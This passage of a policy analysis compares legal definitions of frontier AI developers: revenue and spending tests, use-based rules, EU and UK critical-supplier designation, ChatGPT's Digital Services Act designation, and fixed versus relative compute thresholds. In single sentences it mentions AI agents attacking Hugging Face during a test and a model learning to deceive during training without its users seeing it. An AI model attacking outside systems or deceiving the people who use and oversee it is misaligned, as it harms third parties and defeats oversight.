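Meta has also released open weights, but its advertising revenue makes it a large company under California's test. Two developers could therefore publish equally dangerous weights and have different duties because one also sells advertising. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI, which seems fairer but is harder to calculate. For example, someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising revenue comes from its AI-written answers.

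Spin-offs create a similar gap. California adds together the revenues of a laboratory and its parent while they are under common control. If the parent sells the laboratory, the newly independent company may have had almost no revenue of its own in the preceding year, even though it keeps the same staff, chips and models. A clause about planned spending closes most of this gap.

### Rules for uses

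A use-based definition attaches duties to a task, whichever model performs it. Under the EU AI Act, for example, software that filters job applications is "high-risk" even if its training used almost no computing power. The Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, has revised some of the Act's compliance dates, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

There are good reasons to regulate AI by its use. A small, crude program can reject qualified job applicants as unfairly as a frontier model can, and the employer knows far more about the applicants than the model's developer does. Medical regulators already have experience judging whether a device works for its intended purpose. They can ask how often a program misses a tumour, which is a much clearer question than whether a general-purpose model is safe.

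Rules based on intended use are limited in what they can do about general-purpose models. Software usually counts as a medical device because its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but millions of people may describe their symptoms to a chatbot whose developer never marketed it for either.

Broad use-based rules can also be more burdensome than rules for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe Texas's House Bill 1709, considered until March 2025, which would have required risk management plans and impact assessments from companies that developed, distributed or used AI for decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. An employer who used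 a chatbot to help write the job description might have needed them too.

Their example is a small business, although they say the bill did not apply to users that counted as small businesses. Staff at a somewhat larger company would still have had to answer technical questions that experts find difficult, and some companies would probably have stopped using AI instead.

The more basic objection is that some harms happen before any regulated use. A thief can steal a model's weights while the developer is still training it. A model may also learn to deceive during training, and its eventual customers can neither see nor correct this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no employer, hospital or bank was using them. Use-based rules are worth having for hiring and medicine, but they would not have covered that attack.

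### Suppliers that banks depend on

A provider can also matter because many others rely on it. By October 2026 nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks were using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). If many of them use the same model, they may make the same mistake or lose the service at the same time. Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* reports that the European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to arrange fallbacks.

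The EU has a procedure for designating such suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate a technology company as critical. They consider:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
- how many systemically important institutions rely on it
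- whether banks use it for critical or important functions
- how easily they could switch to another supplier

These criteria resemble the Basel Committee's categories for global banks, especially interconnectedness and substitutability. Supervisors get the information largely from customers, because financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts and submit them. A supplier therefore can't avoid designation simply by under-reporting its importance, as a developer might by under-reporting its training compute. The registers are less reliable when a bank uses a model through another company's software, because the bank may not know how much it depends on the model's developer.

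The authorities published their first list in November 2025. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that it has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Google also develops frontier models, but the list contains no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported this.

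Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation. MetLife went to court to escape its designation, but a technology company may welcome one if it reassures banks choosing a supplier. The duties are also lighter than a bank's. The lead supervisor can demand information, inspect the company, make recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose penalties, but the company does not have to hold extra capital.

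In Britain the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties, usually after a recommendation from the financial regulators. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's web page *Critical third parties*, the test is whether disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury (2024) expected to designate only a small number of suppliers, and it names each one in public regulations.

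The first four critical third parties, in July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

The British regime defines both the companies and the services it covers. JD Supra's *UK HMT Publishes Policy Paper on its Approach to Designation* explains that the Treasury designates a whole company. The regulators then oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. For those services, suppliers must manage risks and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. The regulators can thus supervise BlackRock's investment software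 without supervising the rest of BlackRock. A similar rule could cover an AI model that banks use without covering everything else its developer sells.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act uses a simpler measure of reach, the number of users. The European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. If the population changes enough, the Commission can adjust the number to keep it at about a tenth.

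On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027 OpenAI must meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing what the Act calls systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and mental health. Rules on banks and frontier AI also use the term "systemic risk", but bank failures and catastrophic cyberattacks are not the main concern here.

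OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, three and a half times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people's experience of ChatGPT differs from using a search function, because the chatbot often answers without searching the web. It is still unclear whether the designation covers those answers. The Commission has not designated the chat function separately, but OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which arguably include it.

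An advantage of the user threshold is that it can cover services developed after the law was written. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and four years later the Act covers the service, whichever model OpenAI uses to run it. But legislators chose the Act's categories for an older internet, so a chatbot has to count as a search engine to fit one of them. The developer of an open-weight model may also not know how many people use it.

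### Danger, size and dependence

The Treasury considers Form3, a British payments technology company, critical to the financial system. A legal definition based on how much others depend on a company would therefore cover it. Form3 would fall outside a definition based on danger or size, because its software doesn't raise fears of helping someone make a pathogen and it is far smaller than the companies that spend billions on AI research.

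| Case | Dangerous abilities | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Many others depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form3 | No | No | Yes |
| Hawthorn, before it has finished a model | No | Yes | No |
| A hobbyist who removes the safeguards from a powerful open model | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes for web search; no designation as a supplier to banks |

The three definitions also call for different duties. A company that spends billions on AI research should guard its algorithms and vet its staff, even before it has a finished model. A dangerous model needs testing and secure weights, whoever owns it. A supplier that others depend on needs to keep its service running, which is why Form3 uses several cloud providers at once.

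These duties can conflict. Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable for every customer after the Commerce Department's order in June 2026. That was cautious if the models were dangerous, but for a bank that had built Fable into its payment checks, it would have been the kind of failure DORA is meant to prevent. Supervisors who designate an AI developer under DORA will need a plan for what its customers should do if another authority orders the model offline.

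## Who should draw the line, and how should it be revised?

The European Commission can adjust the Digital Services Act's user threshold when the EU's population changes. Compute thresholds for AI go out of date much faster, so they also need revising. The EU's AI Act gives this job to the Commission, whereas California's officials can only recommend that the legislature make a change.

### The European Commission's power

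Under the official text of *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under powers an existing law gives it. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments vote, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission could therefore replace the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. It can also add benchmarks, which would help clarify when a model matches "the most advanced" models.

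Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it.

Most of the known pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave a lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk (large-scale harm from the most capable models). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory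 threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act since then.

The delay looks less harmful after Kaplan's disclosure in December that some Claude models had advanced the frontier with no more than 10^26 operations. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, as might seem justified from a simple count of models, the presumption would no longer have applied to those models. The Commission could still have designated each one, but only after making a case for it. For now, adding benchmarks would do more good than raising the threshold, because developers could then show more easily that an outdated model no longer belongs in the upper category.

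### California's yearly review

SB 53 tells the California Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider five things:

1. similar thresholds in international standards and federal law
2. the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
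3. whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
4. how simple it is to work out who is covered
5. whether outsiders can verify the answer

Under the first criterion, the department must align its definition with any federal one, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress enacted a threshold of 10^26, the department would therefore probably favour keeping the same number. The third and fourth criteria also favour compute, which developers can plan and count in advance. None of the five criteria concerns how dangerous a model is. But under the statute, the definition should also cover models at the frontier, so the department could recommend a change on the ground that 10^26 misses some of them.

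The first report does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The State of California's tracking page for it, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing date in August. The department stopped taking public comments at the end of May, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and six months before Kaplan's disclosure. It can still consider both events because the statute requires it to assess recent developments.

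The recommendations that Governor Newsom released in November came from a different project, under the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he had signed in September. The order asked the Government Operations Agency to study four changes: outside verifiers working inside large developers' offices, independent checks of the documents developers file, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of reportable incidents. It did not ask the agency to reconsider which models count as frontier.

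SB 53's yearly review adds less flexibility than the law firm BCLP's commentary *From veto to victory* suggests, because the definitions don't change until the legislature passes another law. Companies that persuaded the legislature to narrow the bill in 2025 can lobby again each time the department proposes to widen the definitions.

### The power California removed

Two earlier versions of California's policy would have let officials change the definition themselves. One of them, the vetoed SB 1047, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

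In July 2025, SB 53 still gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Under the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a "large developer" would have been anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, and the 10^26 threshold would have remained in force if there was no regulation. The Attorney General would have weighed almost the same five factors as the Department of Technology does now.

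The Attorney General could not bring less well-funded developers, or developers well behind the frontier, under the law himself. If he found that they might also create catastrophic risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal.

That power would have been useful at the end of 2026, because the Attorney General could have covered a wealthy company with an efficient frontier model, which is neither poor nor behind. The July version also applied its reporting duties to all of a large developer's new foundation models, not only those above 10^26. If Anthropic had trained one model above the threshold, it would have had to publish reports on its more efficient models too.

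But it was reasonable to object to the power, because the Attorney General would also have been the only official who could sue under the law, and so would have decided both whom it covered and whom to take to court. The European Commission has a similar combination of powers, but the Parliament and the Council can block its delegated acts. California could have required the legislature's consent within a fixed time instead of removing the power.

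Ballot proposals in California would let a new commission decide where to draw the line. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, analysed one that would have the commission define a capability threshold for frontier companies. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* includes a compute test of 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation".

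### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, writes and enforces rules for its member brokers in the United States under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 2026 Google and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, called for a similar body for frontier AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped draft a plan for one.

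In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes membership rules for such a body. Any company that maintains a model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. Start-ups above the threshold would be members like any other, because Thomas wants their interests represented and thinks membership would cost little compared with training.

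Thomas gives control of the threshold to the public supervisor rather than the industry body. Membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so if the body controlled the threshold, established companies could set it to suit themselves. The supervisor would later replace the threshold with a capability test, and could also designate companies "plainly structured to evade the rules". A company could appeal an enforcement decision to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. Thomas does not describe a separate appeal against designation.

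His designation power is too narrow for the problem that Kaplan's disclosure revealed. A company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations because its engineers are skilled hasn't structured itself to evade the rules, so it would not be covered until the supervisor changed the general threshold.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the financial model will stay as flexible as its supporters hope. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves, with the SEC to intervene if needed. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and rewrite the exchanges' rules. The private bodies remained, but federal officials made more and more of the decisions.

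Constitutional law also limits self-regulation, because Congress cannot give a private body power over unwilling companies and leave it unsupervised. In a case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body that could block a model's release would have comparable power. Its decisions might be unlawful if the government supervised it too little, but close supervision would bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

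Cato would therefore have separate private bodies test for different dangers, each under the agency that already handles the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. Federal agencies would keep the power to punish. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would set the capability thresholds that define a frontier model, because all the testing bodies would need the same ones.

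This is a serious objection to a private body that can block models, but not to Thomas's method of defining membership. He and Cato agree that public officials should decide who is covered. The Center for Data Innovation makes a similar proposal without the industry body. It wants Congress to direct CAISI to write a definition based on the relevant dangerous capabilities, consult companies on it, and update it regularly.

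CAISI has the technical staff for the job, but it belongs to the department that ordered Anthropic to stop exporting Mythos and Fable and did not explain the technical facts. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the heads of even independent agencies at will, so moving the job elsewhere would not insulate it from politics. Congress could do more by requiring CAISI to publish its reasons and to give notice before a new threshold takes effect.

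### Supervising the whole sector

Bank regulators also watch for risks that build up across many firms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes similar oversight of the AI that laboratories use internally. A government clearing house would pass reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches to groups of experts who could prepare defences. Three measures would determine how strict each laboratory's safeguards had to be: its computing power at risk, the hours its testers had spent attacking the model, and a score for how reliably the model behaved as intended. A laboratory that scaled up faster would automatically need stronger safeguards, much as a bank with riskier assets needs more capital.

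With a sliding scale like this, the exact threshold for the frontier category would matter less, because a small increase in compute would bring only a small increase in duties. But the three measures are much less settled than a bank's risk-weighted assets. For example, a company could add testing hours cheaply by hiring inexperienced testers, so the total would be a poor measure of whether they had found the model's worst weaknesses.

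### A fixed and a relative threshold over three years

Instead of revising a fixed number, lawmakers could tie the threshold to the largest known training run. Suppose one law covers every model above 10^26 operations and another covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. The comparison below rests on three assumptions:

1. The largest known run uses 10^27 operations in 2027, about the figure that David Sacks gave for leading models, and grows fourfold each year.
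2. The compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues.
3. In 2027, a model needs 10^27 operations to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

| Year | Largest known run | Fixed threshold | Relative threshold | Compute needed for the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
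| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^25 |

The two thresholds start at the same number. By 2029 the relative threshold is 16 times higher, while the dangerous ability requires 1/36 of the compute it did at first. Four hypothetical models illustrate the effect, assuming each stays on the market and its developer does not change it.

| Model | Training compute | Released | Has the dangerous ability | Years covered by the fixed threshold | Years covered by the relative threshold |
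|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplar | 2 × 10^26 | 2027 | No | 2027, 2028, 2029 | 2027 |
| Elm | 10^27 | 2027 | Yes | 2027, 2028, 2029 | 2027, 2028 |
| Juniper | 3 × 10^26 | 2028 | Yes | 2028, 2029 | None |
| Maple | 5 × 10^25 | 2029 | Yes | None | None |

The relative threshold works better for Poplar, which was never dangerous in this way. The law stops applying to its developer after a year, instead of imposing the duties indefinitely. With many such models on the market, that would save developers and regulators a lot of work.

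But Elm can still help a novice make a pathogen in 2029, and it leaves the category only because another company trained a bigger model. Juniper has the same ability and never enters the category. A relative threshold compares models with one another without measuring what any of them can do. The law would therefore cover the largest run even if it were harmless, and exempt smaller models even if every model on the market were dangerous.

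The fixed threshold does better on Elm and Juniper, but this is partly luck, because 10^26 is below the compute they needed. It misses Maple, which used a twentieth of Elm's compute and is as dangerous as Elm was two years earlier. The legislature could lower the threshold to 10^25 to catch Maple, but that would also catch a great many harmless models. Only a test of the models' abilities, as in the two-step designs, can distinguish Maple from the harmless ones.

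The law's coverage also depends on how fast the largest run grows. Growth may well slow, because the 2029 run would cost about $22 billion at $2 per chip-hour and the same chip efficiency as before. If the largest run only doubled each year, the relative threshold would be 4 × 10^26 in 2029. The law would then cover Elm in all three years and Juniper in 2028, but it would still miss Juniper in 2029 and Maple altogether.

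### Borrowing from finance and export control

Relative scores work for banks because the Basel Committee collects and publishes the totals, and banks draw their figures from audited accounts. Among AI regulators, only the European Commission gets anything similar, in the estimates that providers send when a model crosses 10^25. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission could therefore calculate a relative threshold from its own files and announce a new number each year. The number would roughly reveal the largest company figure, but no others. California could not do this, because SB 53 does not require developers to report their compute. A threshold based on the largest *publicly*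 known run would be worse, because one company could raise it for all its rivals by announcing a very large run.

Averaging over time stops banks from shrinking for a single day at the end of December. Training compute doesn't need this protection because it is a running total, which a developer can't reduce for the day of an inspection. Averaging makes more sense for revenue, spending or numbers of users, but it delays coverage of fast-growing companies. Hawthorn, the invented start-up, earned $100 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028. A law that used the two-year average of $400 million would still treat it as a small developer in 2029, while California's actual rule would treat it as a large one. If a law uses averaging for AI, high planned research spending should be enough to bring a company under the law sooner.

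Anti-evasion clauses work in finance partly because supervisors can examine a firm's books and see when a transaction has no business purpose. AI regulators usually lack that access, so clauses that don't depend on intent, such as those that add up affiliates' compute, are easier to apply to AI.

To designate individual cases, officials need an agreed account of how harm happens, so that they can give reasons and a court can check them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) lost in court over MetLife, but it could at least argue that the company's failure would spread through exposures and forced sales. Lawmakers disagree more about AI. The July 2025 version of SB 53 set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the number in the final law. The EU's code of practice includes harmful manipulation, which California's definition does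 not.

ESM3, a biology model that generates proteins, shows what this means for an actual designation. Its developers trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway because of the kinds of input and output it handles. The Commission would first have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose, even though ESM3 does not produce the language, images or video named in the Commission's criterion. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) reads the AI Act as requiring a model not only to have high-impact capabilities but also to present systemic risk as the Act separately defines it. On this reading, the Commission would also have to explain how ESM3 could cause large-scale harm, not just show that it is extremely good at designing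 proteins.

That standard is demanding but fair for a decision about a single company. The EU provides most of the protections in FSOC's procedure, including published criteria, reassessment and access to the courts. The three states have no such power, and the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 came with few of these protections.

Exit rules reward a bank for becoming safer. GE Capital left FSOC's list after selling most of its business, and regulators could see the assets were gone. An AI developer can add safeguards to a model it runs on its own servers, or stop offering it. But nothing it does after publishing a model's weights should count as making the model safer, because it can't recall the copies. California's definition has no exit for frontier developers. It covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 would still be a frontier developer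 in 2035. It could stop being a large frontier developer if its revenue fell.

Expiry dates are the easiest feature to copy. An entry in the US holding category for new dual-use items normally lapses after a year, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has to decide whether it still needs the control. This works because the bureau can act on its own to extend the entry or move the item to the regular list. Biden's 2023 order set no expiry date for its temporary compute threshold, which outlasted the order.

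An expiry date would be riskier in a statute that only a legislature can renew. If lawmakers were deadlocked, as the Wassenaar members have been over new entries, the definition and its duties would lapse, so companies that disliked the law would only have to wait. A legislature could avoid this by making the threshold fall to 10^25 if nobody revised it in time. The largest developers would then have a reason to want the review finished, because delay would bring more of their models under the law.
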